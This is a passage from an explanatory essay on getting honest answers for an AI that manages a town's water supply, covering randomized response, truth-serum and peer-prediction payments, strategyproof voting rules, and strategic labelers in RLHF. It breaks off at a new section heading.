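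*Can AI interview?* (2026) has a more suitable design for comparing AI and human interviewers. Participants were randomly assigned to chat with one or the other, and they knew which kind they had. Both kinds of interviewer had the same instructions and used the same chat window. Any difference in candour could come from participants' knowledge of who was interviewing them or from the follow-up questions. A test for the town would combine this design with the dice game, so researchers could compare what people admitted with what they had done.

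Even a favourable result wouldn't settle the question in the reservoir case. Blair and colleagues argue that people misreport when they have in mind an audience that might learn their answer, prefers a particular answer, and could punish them for giving a different one. Using an AI interviewer removes the human interviewer as an audience, but the town's AI is also an audience of this kind.

### A total without names

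The AI needs only the total to set the reserve, and it can estimate that from answers protected by a spinner. But even a street of 100 households is too small for a good estimate, because the standard error is about 12 percentage points. An AI that serves a single household learns very little from one protected answer.

The AI could ask the same household ten times, with a new spin each time. A taker would say yes about seven times and a non-taker about three. If the household says yes seven times, the chance that it is a taker rises from 40% to 95%, so repeating the question weakens the protection the AI promised.

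The AI also has to remove the spinner's noise before training. If it fitted a reward model to the spinner's 540 noes and 460 yeses as if they were direct answers, the reward gap between leaving the water and taking it would be 0.16. The true split of 600 to 400 gives 0.41. The AI can correct for the noise because it chose the spinner's odds, but it couldn't correct for concealment of unknown size.

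None of this works unless households trust it. Sagoe and colleagues describe a study of 1,644 Iranian university students in which 34% fully trusted the crosswise model and 26% had little or no trust in it. In another Iranian study, 89% had at least moderate confidence in the method's privacy protection. In both studies, people who understood the method better tended to trust it more. The AI could let households make their own spinner or draw from ten numbered slips of paper, since they have little reason to trust a spinner on the AI's screen.

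Even a household that trusts the spinner gains only about 7p from an honest answer. That is little reward for reading a page of instructions about it, so the AI may need to offer payment as well as protection.

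## Can payment make honesty worthwhile?

An honest answer to the reservoir question is worth about 7p to a household that would take the water. The AI could add a payment, but a flat fee for filling in the form would reward lies and honest answers equally. An honest answer has to earn more than a false one, even though the AI can't tell them apart. Economists call a procedure incentive-compatible if, under stated assumptions, an honest answer serves the respondent best.

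### Naming a price

Such procedures exist for things that people buy and sell. Suppose the AI gives a household a voucher for extra water and is trying to find the lowest price the household would accept for it. Under the procedure that Becker, DeGroot and Marschak published in 1964, the household writes down a price, and the AI then draws a price at random between £0 and £100. If the drawn price is at least as high as the written one, the AI buys the voucher at the drawn price. Otherwise the household keeps the voucher.

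Suppose the voucher is worth £40 to the household. The table shows the value of what the household ends up with, whether money or the voucher.

| Price drawn | Household writes £25 | Household writes £40 | Household writes £60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| £20 | £40 (keeps it) | £40 (keeps it) | £40 (keeps it) |
| £30 | £30 (sells) | £40 (keeps it) | £40 (keeps it) |
| £50 | £50 (sells) | £50 (sells) | £40 (keeps it) |
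| £70 | £70 (sells) | £70 (sells) | £70 (sells) |

The written price determines whether there is a sale but not how much the AI pays, so a household does at least as well by writing its honest price as any other, whatever the draw. It may sell too cheaply if it understates its price, or miss a good sale if it overstates it.

People still make mistakes with this procedure. Cason and Plott argued in 2014 that many people confuse it with an auction in which they get the price they write. Bull, Courty and colleagues (2019) broadly replicated the mistakes, but found that this confusion couldn't also explain people's choices in closely related versions. Small mistakes also cost little. If every draw from £0 to £100 is equally likely, a household that writes £50 instead of its true value of £40 loses only 50p on average.

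### Why a motive has no price tag

The procedure works because the AI carries out the trade, so the household is bound by the price it wrote. For the reservoir question, the AI could ask for the lowest sum at which a household would take its neighbours' water, then draw a sum at random. If the draw met the household's price, the AI would pay the household and cut the neighbours' supply. The household would have a good reason to answer accurately, but the AI would know who had taken what, so the answer would be the household's price for taking water while observed.

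The AI can't wait and check the answers either. An employer can compare a forecast with the weather and pay the forecaster accordingly, but if no one can ever find out whether a household took water, the AI has nothing to compare its answer with. A trial with unmetered taps gives only a total for 200 households, so the AI still can't tell whom to pay. It can judge one household's answer only by using the answers of the others.

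### The Bayesian truth serum

Paying households to agree with the majority would make things worse, since a taker who expects most of the town to say no would say no as well. In 2004 Drazen Prelec proposed a scoring method, the Bayesian truth serum, that avoids this. Each household answers the question and also predicts what share of the town will say yes. An answer scores well if it turns out to be more common than people predicted:

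score for an answer = ln(share who gave it / average predicted share)

Suppose that 40% of the town says yes and the average prediction was 25%. Then

yes: ln(0.40 / 0.25) = ln 1.6 = 0.47

no: ln(0.60 / 0.75) = ln 0.8 = −0.22

Before the results are in, each household has some reason to expect its own honest answer to be the surprisingly common one. Lee (2023), in *Cheap Talk with the Bayesian Truth Serum*, explains that a person's own opinion is a "sample of one". A household that would take the water knows of at least one taker, so it tends to think takers are more common than other people do. Suppose takers predict that 35% will say yes and the rest predict 20%, which averages out at about 25%. A taker believes its own 35% and knows that others guessed lower, so it expects yes to be more common than the average prediction. A household that would leave the water alone expects 80% to say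 no, and expects the takers' guesses to pull the average prediction below that. Only the takers turn out to be right, but both groups had reason to expect a higher payment for answering honestly.

The full score has a second part, which rewards accurate predictions. If x is the share of the town that gave each answer and y is the share that the household predicted, this part is

α × [x(yes) × ln(y(yes) / x(yes)) + x(no) × ln(y(no) / x(no))]

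The AI chooses α, which sets how much predictions matter. With α at 1, a household that predicted 20% loses about 0.10 points and one that predicted 35% loses less than 0.01. (Prelec uses a geometric average of the predictions, so the average shares for yes and no needn't add up to exactly 100%. The sums here ignore this.)

When α is 1, the scores add up to zero, so the AI needs no budget. In the town, though, it would take money from the households that would leave the water alone and give it to those that would take the water.

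Prelec proved that honesty is an equilibrium: a household does best by being honest if it expects everyone else to be honest. In the town's first survey, most takers lied. If only 10% say yes and the average prediction is still 25%, a yes scores ln 0.4, or −0.92, and a no scores ln 1.2, or 0.18, so an honest taker scores 1.10 points less than one who lies. If households expect each other to lie and predict that only 8% will say yes, a yes scores well again. So the payment encourages honesty only if people's predictions allow for how much lying there is.

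### Peer prediction

*Eliciting Informative Feedback* (Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, 2004) introduces peer prediction, a method for product reviews that doesn't ask reviewers for predictions. A computer uses one reviewer's report to forecast what a second reviewer will report, and pays the first reviewer according to how accurate the forecast was.

In their example, a product is equally likely to be good or bad. A good one pleases 85% of buyers and a bad one 45%. A disappointed buyer should still think there is a 54% chance that the next buyer was pleased, so if the site paid her for matching the next buyer's report, she would pretend to be pleased. Under peer prediction, an honest report produces the 54% forecast, which she believes, and scores −0.69 on average. A false report produces a 71% forecast, which she thinks is too high, and scores −0.75 on average. The site can add the same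 amount to every score so that nobody owes money.

Suppose instead that every buyer claims to be pleased, whatever happened. The computer still gives a 71% chance to something that is now certain, so each buyer scores ln 0.71, or −0.34. The average when everyone is honest is about −0.63, so buyers earn more by giving the site no information. This is an uninformative equilibrium. Kong, Schoenebeck and Ligett (2016) point out in *Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal* that honesty is typically not the best-paid equilibrium. The town's households could reach a similar equilibrium without conspiring, since 900 of them already say no.

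Miller and colleagues suggest subtracting each reviewer's score from another reviewer's, so that the group as a whole can't gain by colluding. This removes the extra profit from everyone giving the same answer, but a single reviewer still has no reason to answer honestly when the others don't.

In *Trick or Treat*, Gao, Mao and colleagues (2014) ran the first controlled online experiment on peer prediction, with groups playing a repeated game in real time. Players learned to coordinate on uninformative equilibria, while most players were truthful when the game didn't use peer prediction.

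A yes-or-no question is also difficult because households are tempted to different degrees, and each must decide how much temptation counts as a yes. *Binary-Report Peer Prediction for Real-Valued Signal Spaces* (Frongillo, Kash and Monroe, 2025) studies people who turn richer information into a yes or no by applying a cut-off. It finds that several well-known payment rules support only certain cut-offs, even when the simpler theory would allow any of them. The payments might therefore change what households mean by yes.

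### 69p against £20

At £1 a point, the truth serum pays a taker 47p for honestly saying yes and charges 22p for saying no, so honesty is worth 69p. A taker who expected 35% of the town to say yes would have expected honesty to be worth only about 50p. Suppose the taker also sees a 2.5% chance that a yes will get out, which would cost it £800 in lost goodwill. The expected loss from saying yes is £20, far more than the gain from honesty, so it says no.

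Prelec's proof leaves out this loss. It assumes that the household cares only about its score.

Miller and colleagues discuss the problem for reviewers with a conflict of interest, such as a restaurant owner's friends. Multiplying every payment by the same number doesn't change which answer scores best, so the AI can raise the payments until they outweigh the outside interest. To outweigh an outside interest of £20, the truth serum would have to pay about £29 a point. Peer prediction would have to pay roughly £300 a point, because honesty was worth only 0.06 or 0.07 points in the product example.

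At £29 a point, a household that honestly says it would leave the water alone could lose about £9. To prevent this, the AI could give every household an extra £10, at a total cost of £10,000. A better reserve is worth £20 to each household, or £20,000 to the town, so this might be affordable. But if households think there is a 10% chance of a leak, their expected loss is £80. This raises the rate to about £115 a point and the total cost to about £38,000, which is more than the better reserve is worth.

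Payment can also make a leak more likely. A taker would receive about £23 and everyone else about £1, so anyone who saw a household's bank statement would know its answer. The AI could reduce this risk by asking 20 questions and paying only for the total score.

Small payments are more useful when households already feel safe. Without payment, a household will be honest only if it thinks the chance of a leak is below about 1 in 12,000. An extra 69p raises this limit to about 1 in 1,000. A spinner or some other form of randomized response might lower the perceived risk that far, though a promise of confidentiality probably wouldn't.

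### Other conditions

The truth serum assumes that people start with the same beliefs about the town and differ only because of their own motives. A retired meter reader, however, might have seen how many people help themselves when a meter breaks. She would never do it herself, but she expects yes to be surprisingly common, so a false yes would pay her the most. Miller and colleagues face the same problem when reviewers have information that the computer lacks, and suggest asking reviewers separately for their background beliefs before they try the product.

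Peer prediction also requires the AI to know the shared beliefs, because it calculates its forecasts from them. Miller and colleagues propose estimating these beliefs from past ratings. In the town, those ratings would be the answers to the first survey, 300 of which were false noes.

The truth serum also needs many respondents, so that no household's answer noticeably changes the result it is scored against. On a street of ten households, a single yes moves the share of yes answers by 10 percentage points. Even in a large town, households can raise their scores by coordinating their answers. If 50 households that would leave the water alone agree to say yes, the share rises from 40% to 45%, and each scores 0.59 instead of −0.22. In peer prediction, the AI can make such deals harder by choosing which answers to compare only after everyone has responded.

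### Does the truth serum work in practice?

Weaver and Prelec (2013), in *Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum*, tested the method mainly by asking people whether they recognised things. According to Lee, they found that it reduced deliberate deception and carelessness. They warned that it might do little about answers biased by social norms or habits of thought, since people may not notice their own bias.

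Lee tested the truth serum on a question closer to the reservoir. In an experiment with 380 participants, one group earned up to $6 and then chose between keeping it all and giving $5 to a children's cancer hospital. The other groups only imagined the choice. Some of them read what economists call a cheap talk script, which explained that people answer imaginary questions differently from real ones. Some learned that the participants with the top 5% of truth-serum scores would earn $20 each, and some got both the script and the chance to earn $20.

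| Group | Chose to donate |
|---|---|
| Imagined choice | 61.3% |
| Imagined choice with cheap talk | 47.9% |
| Imagined choice with truth serum | 45.3% |
| Imagined choice with both | 29.5% |
| Real choice | 29.7% |

The truth serum closed about half of the gap between the imagined choice and the real one, and adding the script closed the rest. Lee thinks the script helps people see what they would really do, while the money gives them a reason to admit it. With only 73 to 80 people in each group, chance could easily have produced a 10-point difference between the last two rows, so the near-perfect match is partly luck. People in the real group had also worked for their money, which may have made them keener to keep it.

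Earlier results from China were less encouraging. In 2010, Barrage and Lee asked people about donating tents for disaster relief. When the donation was real, 48% gave money, but 79% said they would give when the question was hypothetical. The truth serum lowered the hypothetical figure only to 77%. It worked better for a legal hotline for pollution victims, where it lowered the hypothetical figure from 83% to 55%, compared with 32% who gave real money.

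Lee also asked how much people would need to be paid to give up Facebook for a week. The median was $4.94 when the choice was imagined and $15.61 when it was real. With the truth serum, the median for the imagined choice was $5.03, so the serum made almost no difference. Few people are ashamed of liking Facebook, and the imagined answers were probably wrong because people misjudged what a week without it would be like, which a bonus for honesty can't fix.

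### When people see how the payment works

In *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022) tested a payment rule on students who had nothing to hide. A computer picked a red or a blue urn at random. It told each student the chance that the urn was red, such as 80%, and asked the student to report that chance, which only required repeating the number.

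A student who reported a chance q that the urn was red had a chance of 1 − (1 − q)² of winning $8 if it was red, and 1 − q² if it was blue. If the true chance of red is 80%, a student who reports it honestly wins 96% of the time when the urn is red and 36% when it is blue, or 84% overall. A student who reports 70% instead wins 91% and 51% of the time, or 83% overall. The false report lowers the overall chance of winning by one percentage point but makes winning much more likely if the urn is blue.

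Every student learned that an accurate report gave the best chance of winning. The groups, of about 60 students each, differed in what else they could see.

| Information about the payment | False reports |
|---|---|
| No odds | 21.7% |
| The odds for each possible report | 41.5% |
| The odds, with a calculator to combine them | 32.5% |

Showing students the incentives nearly doubled the rate of false reports. Many of these reports were closer to 50% than the true number was. One student explained that reporting 50% wins three-quarters of the time whichever urn comes up. In another group, students learned the odds gradually from feedback, and the rate of false reports rose from 21.7% in the first two rounds to 34.2% in the last two.

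Showing participants the odds can change what a study finds. Danz and colleagues repeated a well-known experiment on why men enter competitions more often than women. When participants didn't see the odds, men were more overconfident than women, as in the original, and this helped explain why they entered more often. When participants saw the odds, the gap in confidence disappeared.

The rule was meant to be an improvement because it pays in chances to win a prize, an approach Miller and colleagues had recommended for people who dislike risk. Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2024) later reviewed the experiments on this and other methods in *Evaluating Behavioral Incentive Compatibility* and concluded that the most popular ways of paying people for their beliefs discourage honesty in practice.

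The town's AI could hide the formula and tell households that honesty pays best. That would be false for a taker who fears exposure as much as losing £20 and whose reward is 69p. Miller and colleagues suggest having independent auditors vouch for a payment system, since few people will check the mathematics themselves. But an auditor could only confirm that honesty earns the highest score, and the taker is worried about exposure.

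### Paying the people who train AI

Payment may work better for labelers, the people whose judgments developers use to train AI. Someone comparing two chatbot answers about gardening has little to hide and is mainly tempted to save effort. Staff at the news site Slashdot noticed that some moderators rated comments faster than anyone could read them. A fairly small payment might be enough to get a labeler to read both answers.

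In *Mechanism Design for Alignment via Human Feedback*, Manyika, Wooldridge and Gan (2025) model labelers who choose how hard to work and whether to report truthfully. They want a payment scheme under which, roughly, labelers can't settle on answers that ignore the task, honest reporting is an equilibrium, and effort is worthwhile. They hope to prove that their proposed scheme, Acyclic Peer Agreement, has all three properties.

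*Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) applies peer prediction to language models instead of people. Its score rewards honest and informative answers by measuring how well one model's answers help to predict another's, so it doesn't need a trusted answer key. Training with this score restored most of the truthfulness a model had lost through earlier malicious training. The training could shape the model's answers through the score alone, whereas a household also has to consider its neighbours.

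Labelers may also care about what the finished AI does. Suppose an AI averages people's opinions, and a labeler thinks there is a 60% chance that answer A is better than answer B. If she expects others to say 40%, she can pull the average towards her own view by reporting 100%. *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation* (2024) makes truthful reporting the best strategy for such labelers, using ideas from mechanism design, the branch of economics that designs rules for people who may act strategically.

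The Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) payment, a standard tool for making honesty worthwhile, charges each person for the loss their answer causes everyone else. Suppose the AI must decide whether to fit meters in a street of three households. One would pay £50 to avoid meters, and the others would pay £30 and £10 to have them. The AI fits no meters, because £50 is more than the others' total of £40. Without the first household, the others would have got meters, which are worth £40 to them, so the first household pays £40. Claiming £500 wouldn't have changed the decision or the bill. If avoiding meters were worth only £35 to it, exaggerating to win would leave it £5 worse off.

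VCG gives people a reason to state accurately how much they want an outcome, provided that doing so has no other drawback for them. But the neighbours may wonder why a household would pay £50 to avoid a meter. A household that expects this may bid nothing and let the AI fit the meter.

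## What if every answer changes what the AI does for everyone?

The AI could choose a decision rule under which nobody can get a better outcome for themselves by lying, whatever the others report, instead of paying people to be honest. Economists call such a rule strategyproof. It removes only one reason for lying, the wish to steer the outcome, so a household that fears its neighbours' opinion may still lie.

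### One ration for five households

Suppose the AI must give each of the five households on a street the same daily water ration. A larger ration is more convenient but drains the reservoir sooner, so each household has an ideal ration that balances the two. The ideals are 200, 400, 500, 600 and 1,000 litres, and each household likes a ration less the further it is from its ideal.

If everyone is honest and the AI takes the average, the ration is 5.4. But if the last household reports 33, the five reports add up to 50 and the ration is 10. The household must know what the others will report to get exactly 10, but even a rough guess gets it much closer than an honest report would.

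The others can do the same. Suppose the AI accepts any report from 0 to 33. The other four households all want less than 10, so they report 0, and the ration falls to 33/5, or 6.6. That is still more than any of them wants, but they can't report less than 0. The reports settle at 0, 0, 0, 0 and 33, from which the AI can learn only who wants more than 6.6 and who wants less.

Now suppose the AI takes the median, the middle report in order of size. With honest reports the ration is 5. If the last household reports 33, the median is still 5. That household can move the median only by reporting less than 5, which takes the ration further from what it wants. The household that wants 2 can move it only by reporting more than 5, which has the same drawback, and the household that wants 5 already has it. Each household does best by being honest, and it can see this without knowing anything about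 the others.

*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) explains strategyproof rules in terms of menus. Other people's reports fix a menu of possible outcomes for each person, and a rule is strategyproof if an honest report always gets that person the best outcome on their menu. Under the median, the last household's menu runs from 4 to 5, and honestly reporting 10 gets it 5. Under averaging, its menu runs from 3.4 to 10, but honestly reporting 10 gets it only 5.4, so it has a reason to lie.

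### Why the median needs a single line

Economists call preferences like these single-peaked. All the options lie along one line. Each person has one favourite point and likes the others less the further they are from it in either direction.

The median stops being strategyproof when someone has two peaks. Suppose the last household wants 10 for its vegetable garden. A ration of 5 wouldn't save the garden, and if the garden is going to die anyway, the household would rather keep more water in the reservoir. So it ranks 10 first, then 4, then 5. If it reports 4 instead of 10, the reports are 2, 4, 4, 5 and 6, and the household gains by lying because the median drops from 5 to 4.

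In many decisions, the options can't be arranged along a line. The town might have to choose between a hosepipe ban, meters and a higher price for water, and a household could rank these in any of six orders. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, which Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved separately in the 1970s, applies to choices like this. Suppose a rule always picks one winner, at least three options can win, and people may rank the options in any order. Then either one particular person always gets their favourite, or somebody can sometimes gain by misreporting their ranking.

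The theorem doesn't tell us how often such situations arise, or whether people would notice them. It also doesn't cover a choice between two options, where a majority vote is strategyproof because voting against one's favourite can only hurt it. (The payment schemes that economists use for truthful bidding avoid the theorem by assuming that people value outcomes in money.)

Drawing lots helps only a little. In 1978 Gibbard extended the theorem to rules that use chance. Any such rule that is strategyproof must amount to a lottery over simpler rules, each of which either lets one person decide or only ever chooses between the same two options. For example, the AI could pick a household at random and do what that household wants. Nobody would have a reason to lie, but the result might suit almost no other household.

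### Training as an election

Developers who train an AI on many people's comparisons are running a kind of election. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that when people with different preferences answer the comparisons, the Bradley-Terry scores rank the options by a voting rule called the Borda count. An option's Borda count is the share of people who prefer it to another option, averaged over all the other options. Their proof assumes unlimited data and comparisons drawn evenly from all possible pairs.

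Voting theorists have long known that people can manipulate a Borda count. Suppose 520 households prefer the hosepipe ban to meters, the other 480 prefer meters to the ban, and everyone likes the price rise least. The 480 could pretend to like the ban least.

| Who lies | Ban | Meters | Price rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 76% | 74% | 0% |
| The 480 put the ban last | 52% | 74% | 24% |
| The 520 also put meters last | 52% | 48% | 50% |

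With honest answers, the ban narrowly wins. If the 480 lie, meters win easily, though 41 liars would be enough for meters to win. If the 520 retaliate, the ban wins again, but the price rise that nobody wants comes within two points of it. A reward model trained on those last answers would score the price rise above meters, although all 1,000 households prefer meters to the price rise.

The Borda count can also give a poor result when everyone is honest, because a comparison doesn't record how much a person cares. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that helps students apply to college. Most of its users come from well-off families. If 80% of users are slightly annoyed by information about the Pell Grant, which helps low-income students pay for college, and 20% badly need that information, the chatbot learns to leave it out. The 20% then have a reason to lie in other comparisons,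 because doing so might move the grant up the ranking.

Siththaranjan and colleagues suggest fitting a range of possible scores to each option instead of a single score. A wide range is a sign that people may disagree about the option, so developers can look into it before they release the system. But this method doesn't give people a reason to be honest.

### How one labeler can spoil the result

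In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) studied what happens when labelers lie to steer an AI towards their own preferences. In their model, each outcome has measurable features, and a labeler's reward is a weighted sum of them. In the town, the features might be how much water goes to gardens and how much to the river, and the weights would be how much a labeler cares about each. Labelers compare pairs of outcomes, and their answers follow the Bradley-Terry formula. A strategic labeler makes up false weights and answers every question as a person with those weights would. The AI is supposed to find the policy with the highest total reward according to everyone's true weights.

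One of the paper's examples, adapted to the town, has a gardener who cares only about gardens and an angler who cares only about the river. Plan A gives 0.5 to gardens and 0.5 to the river. Plan B gives 0.75 to gardens and nothing to the river. If both labelers are honest, plan A is worth 1 in total and plan B is worth 0.75, so a method that maximises the total selects plan A.

The gardener can do better by pretending to dislike a full river as much as she likes gardens. Plan A then seems worth nothing to her, because the river cancels out the gardens, and the plan's apparent total drops to the angler's 0.5. The AI chooses plan B, and she gets 0.75 instead of 0.5.

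Protecting the worst-off labeler doesn't solve the problem. MaxMin-RLHF, a method designed for groups with mixed preferences, chooses the plan that gives its worst-off labeler the highest reward. Suppose the angler now cares equally about gardens and the river. Plan A gives both labelers 0.5, while plan B gives the gardener 0.75 and the angler 0.375, so the method chooses A. If the gardener tells the same lie as before, plan A appears to give her nothing, so the method chooses B instead.

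A single liar can destroy almost all of the value. Suppose ten labelers each value plan A at £9.99, and an eleventh gets nothing from it. Plan B is worth 1p to the eleventh and nothing to the others. The AI accepts claims of up to £100, so the eleventh claims that plan B is worth £100 to him. The AI then chooses plan B, giving up £99.90 of value to gain 1p. In the proof by Kleine Buening and colleagues, the liar does this by claiming to care about a feature of plan B that nobody cares about. The loss is so large because the honest labelers' claims are far below the limit. If each of them valued plan A at close to £100, one liar couldn't outbid them.

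### The price of a strategyproof method

Kleine Buening and colleagues also proved that, in the worst case, a strategyproof method must do *k* times worse than the best policy, where *k* is the number of labelers. With all 1,000 households as labelers, the AI would in that case achieve a thousandth of the total reward it could have achieved.

The proof relies on the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem. If the AI always obeys one labeler, she may choose something worth 1 to her and nothing to anyone else, even though everyone else shares a different favourite that she likes nearly as much as her own. The AI then achieves a total value of 1 when it could have achieved almost *k*.

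Choosing the labeler at random doesn't avoid this. Suppose a town of 1,000 households can afford one standpipe. Each household would get £1 of benefit if it were at their own gate, 99p if it were in the town square and next to nothing if it were at someone else's gate. The square is therefore worth £990 to the town, but whichever household the AI picks will ask for its own gate, which is worth about £1 to the whole town. A rule that always chooses between the same two sites is unlikely to help either, because with so many possible sites, the square will probably not be one of the two.

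This bound describes the worst case, and a strategyproof method may do much better on an ordinary problem. If every household's first choice were the square, the random rule would choose it every time. The rule does badly in the standpipe example because it uses only first choices, so it can't choose the excellent compromise that is everyone's second choice.

### A median for each feature

To do better, Kleine Buening and colleagues adapt the median to RLHF in a method they call the Pessimistic Median of MLEs. An MLE, or maximum likelihood estimate, is the set of weights that makes a labeler's recorded answers most probable.

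The AI estimates each labeler's weights separately, and a range around each estimate that probably contains the weight she reported. For each feature, it then takes the median weight across labelers. Because the estimates are uncertain, it scores each policy using the least favourable medians that the ranges allow, and chooses the policy with the best score.

In the example of the gardener and the angler, the lie about the river worked because the AI added the weights together, so a strong false dislike cancelled out a real liking. Taking the median instead limits what one labeler can do. If most labelers put a positive weight on the river, the median stays positive however much the gardener claims to hate it.

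This works only if the AI can adjust each feature separately. Kleine Buening and colleagues assume that the possible policies form a hyperrectangle, a box with one dimension for each feature, so the AI can combine any amount of one feature with any amount of another. Each feature then becomes a separate vote along a single line, and the best policy depends only on the sign of each median. For example, gardens get as much water as possible if the median weight on them is positive and as little as possible if it is negative.

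The assumption also explains how this method can approach the best policy despite the bound of *k*. The examples behind the bound involve options that exclude each other, such as possible sites for a single standpipe, so they don't form a box. The reservoir options don't form one in a drought either, because more water for gardens leaves less for the river.

Honesty would be exactly optimal if the AI knew everyone's reported weights, but it has to estimate them from a limited number of noisy answers. A labeler who cares slightly about the river may worry that noise will make her weight look negative, so she has some reason to exaggerate. The upper limit on what a labeler could gain by lying shrinks as each labeler makes more comparisons, halving when the number of comparisons quadruples. But the comparisons must cover every kind of policy that a lie could bring about, because the AI is easiest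 to fool about features it has rarely asked about.

More labelers also bring the learned policy closer to the best one, provided that each labeler makes enough comparisons. If the number of labelers doubles, each may need four times as many comparisons to keep the estimation error from growing. This result also assumes that labelers are drawn at random from one population and that their median preference approaches the average as their number grows. That is reasonable if opinions are spread evenly around the middle, but not if 600 households slightly prefer not to water gardens and 400 badly want to. The median preference for watering is then slightly negative however many households the AI asks, so the gardens get as little water as possible.

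Voting on each decision has the same weakness. Wojtowicz and colleagues show that an AI can be strategyproof by taking a majority vote on each question it will face, provided that people's rewards are weighted sums of features. Nobody gains by exaggerating because the AI counts only which side each person is on, but this also means that a majority with a slight preference defeats a minority with a strong one.

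Wojtowicz and colleagues also find that ordinary RLHF can have the same average effect as obeying a random labeler, but only under special conditions. Among other things, labelers must always pick the option they prefer, and each must supply the same share of the labels on every kind of question. The trained system must also choose each option roughly as often as labelers prefer it, so an option preferred by 60% of labelers is chosen about 60% of the time. Developers usually train the system to aim for the highest score instead, which brings back the problems of the Borda count. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (An and Du, 2026) still lists robustness to strategic manipulation as an unsolved problem.

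### Giving more weight to accurate labelers

Many developers collect feedback repeatedly, which allows them to trust some labelers more than others. Hao and Duan (2024), in *Online Learning from Strategic Human Feedback in LLM Fine-Tuning*, propose a rule for doing this without payments. In each round, labelers report how likely it is that one response is better than another. The system averages their reports, giving some labelers more weight than others, and releases an updated model. It then learns from customers which response was really better, and updates each labeler's weight:

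new weight = old weight × (1 − α × (report − outcome)²)

The outcome is 1 if customers preferred the first response and 0 if they preferred the second. The number α sets how heavily the system penalizes mistakes. When a labeler judges several pairs in a round, the system averages the squared errors.

Suppose a labeler thinks there is a 70% chance that the first response is better. If she reports 70%, her squared error is 0.09 when she is right and 0.49 when she is wrong, for an average of 0.21. If she reports 100%, her squared error is 0 or 1, for an average of 0.30. For five labelers and 100 rounds, Hao and Duan's formula sets α at about 0.12. If she faced the same choice in every round, reporting 70% would leave her with about three times as much weight on average as reporting 100%.

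Simple averaging fails in this setting because it never identifies which labeler is most accurate. The median worked for the five households because each wanted a ration close to its ideal, but it fails here because Hao and Duan's labelers want the system to use their own report. Under the median, they do best by guessing what the others will say, and they may all end up reporting a number that none of them believes.

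Hao and Duan tested their rule on summaries of Reddit posts, using randomly generated labelers and outcomes. With their rule, the gap between the system's error and the best single labeler's error shrank over time, but it persisted with averaging and the median.

The rule depends on two assumptions that don't hold for the reservoir. First, the system must eventually find out the right answer. The town's AI can't do that for the reservoir, and a ration of 5 isn't right or wrong in the way a forecast is. Second, labelers must care only about their weight. A household that cared about one decision could build up a large weight by answering everything else honestly for years, then use that weight to lie about the decision it cared about.

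### Working for one's own reward first

Lying can also require people to give something up, even without a special scoring rule. In *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*, Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues (2020) study a robot that helps several people but doesn't know at first what each of them wants. In the version they analyse most closely, people first act for themselves and keep the reward. The robot infers their preferences from these choices, then acts to maximise their total reward. To mislead the robot, a person must first choose something worse for themselves.

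Suppose each household decides how to use its own spare water this summer, and the AI then picks one use for the town's spare water. One household values gardens at 3, ponds at 2 and car washing at 0. It expects the other households' choices to be evenly split between ponds and car washing, and it knows the AI settles ties in favour of car washing. If it honestly chooses its garden, the AI picks car washing, which is worth nothing to it. If it fills a pond instead, the AI picks ponds, and the household gains 2 from that decision. By lying, it loses 1, the difference in value between its own garden and its own pond.

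Whether the household benefits from lying depends on how much its own use matters compared with the AI's decision. Fickinger, Critch and colleagues (2020) call this ratio β in a second paper, *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*. If β is 1, the household loses 1 and gains 2 by lying, so it lies. If β is 3, it would lose 3 to gain 2, so it is honest.

They prove a general condition for rewards that are whole numbers from 0 to M: honesty is the best strategy under any decision rule if

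β > M

In the water example, a household that lies gives up at least one point of its own reward, which leaves it worse off by at least β. Lying can't gain it more than M, the most the AI's decision can be worth. M is 3 here, so any β above 3 would keep every household honest, whatever the others did.

If rewards needn't be whole numbers, a lie may cost very little. Let γ be the smallest gap between anyone's best option and their next best. The condition becomes

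β > M/γ

If a household values its garden at 3 and a pond at 2.9, γ is 0.1 and β must exceed 30 to guarantee honesty, though people may also be honest at lower values. In one simulation, a robot learned from two people moving around a grid, and the strategic person had reason to be honest only when β was above 100.

Even a small cost can help, though. Suppose three people each vote for one of three options, and a random draw breaks ties. Each voter's values for the options add up to 1. One voter values A at 0.5, B at 0.4 and C at 0.1, and the other two have voted for B and C. If she votes for A, there is a three-way tie, which is worth 1/3 to her on average. If she votes for B, it wins and she gets 0.4, so she does better by voting for her second choice.

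Now suppose she also receives whatever she votes for, with β at 1. Voting for A is worth 0.5 + 0.33 = 0.83 and voting for B is worth 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8, so she is now better off voting honestly. Fickinger and colleagues calculated that a third of the possible ways to divide the point give a voter some reason to vote strategically when β is 0, but only a ninth do when β is 1.

β rises when people do more for themselves while the AI watches, and falls when the AI makes more decisions based on what it saw. If the AI watched one summer's gardening and then ran the reservoir for 20 years, β might be about 1/20. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite problem would then return almost in full, as Fickinger and colleagues proved for cases where people's own rewards matter little enough. Manipulation isn't protected by being difficult, either. For one common way of learning from demonstrations, they found that a computer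 can quickly work out the most effective misleading behaviour.

People's choices also tend to reveal only their favourites. If one person values three options at 0.6, 0.4 and 0, and another values them at 0, 0.4 and 0.6, the middle option has the highest total value, but neither person would choose it. Fickinger and colleagues suggest letting people act several times and rewarding them only for choices they haven't made before, so that the robot also learns their second and third choices.

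They argue that Microsoft's chatbot Tay would not have learned to post racist messages if it had learned from people's work accounts, because those people would have faced consequences for offensive examples. For the reservoir, the same consequences could make matters worse, because a taker can protect its reputation by leaving the water alone whenever someone might be watching.

### Steering with honest answers

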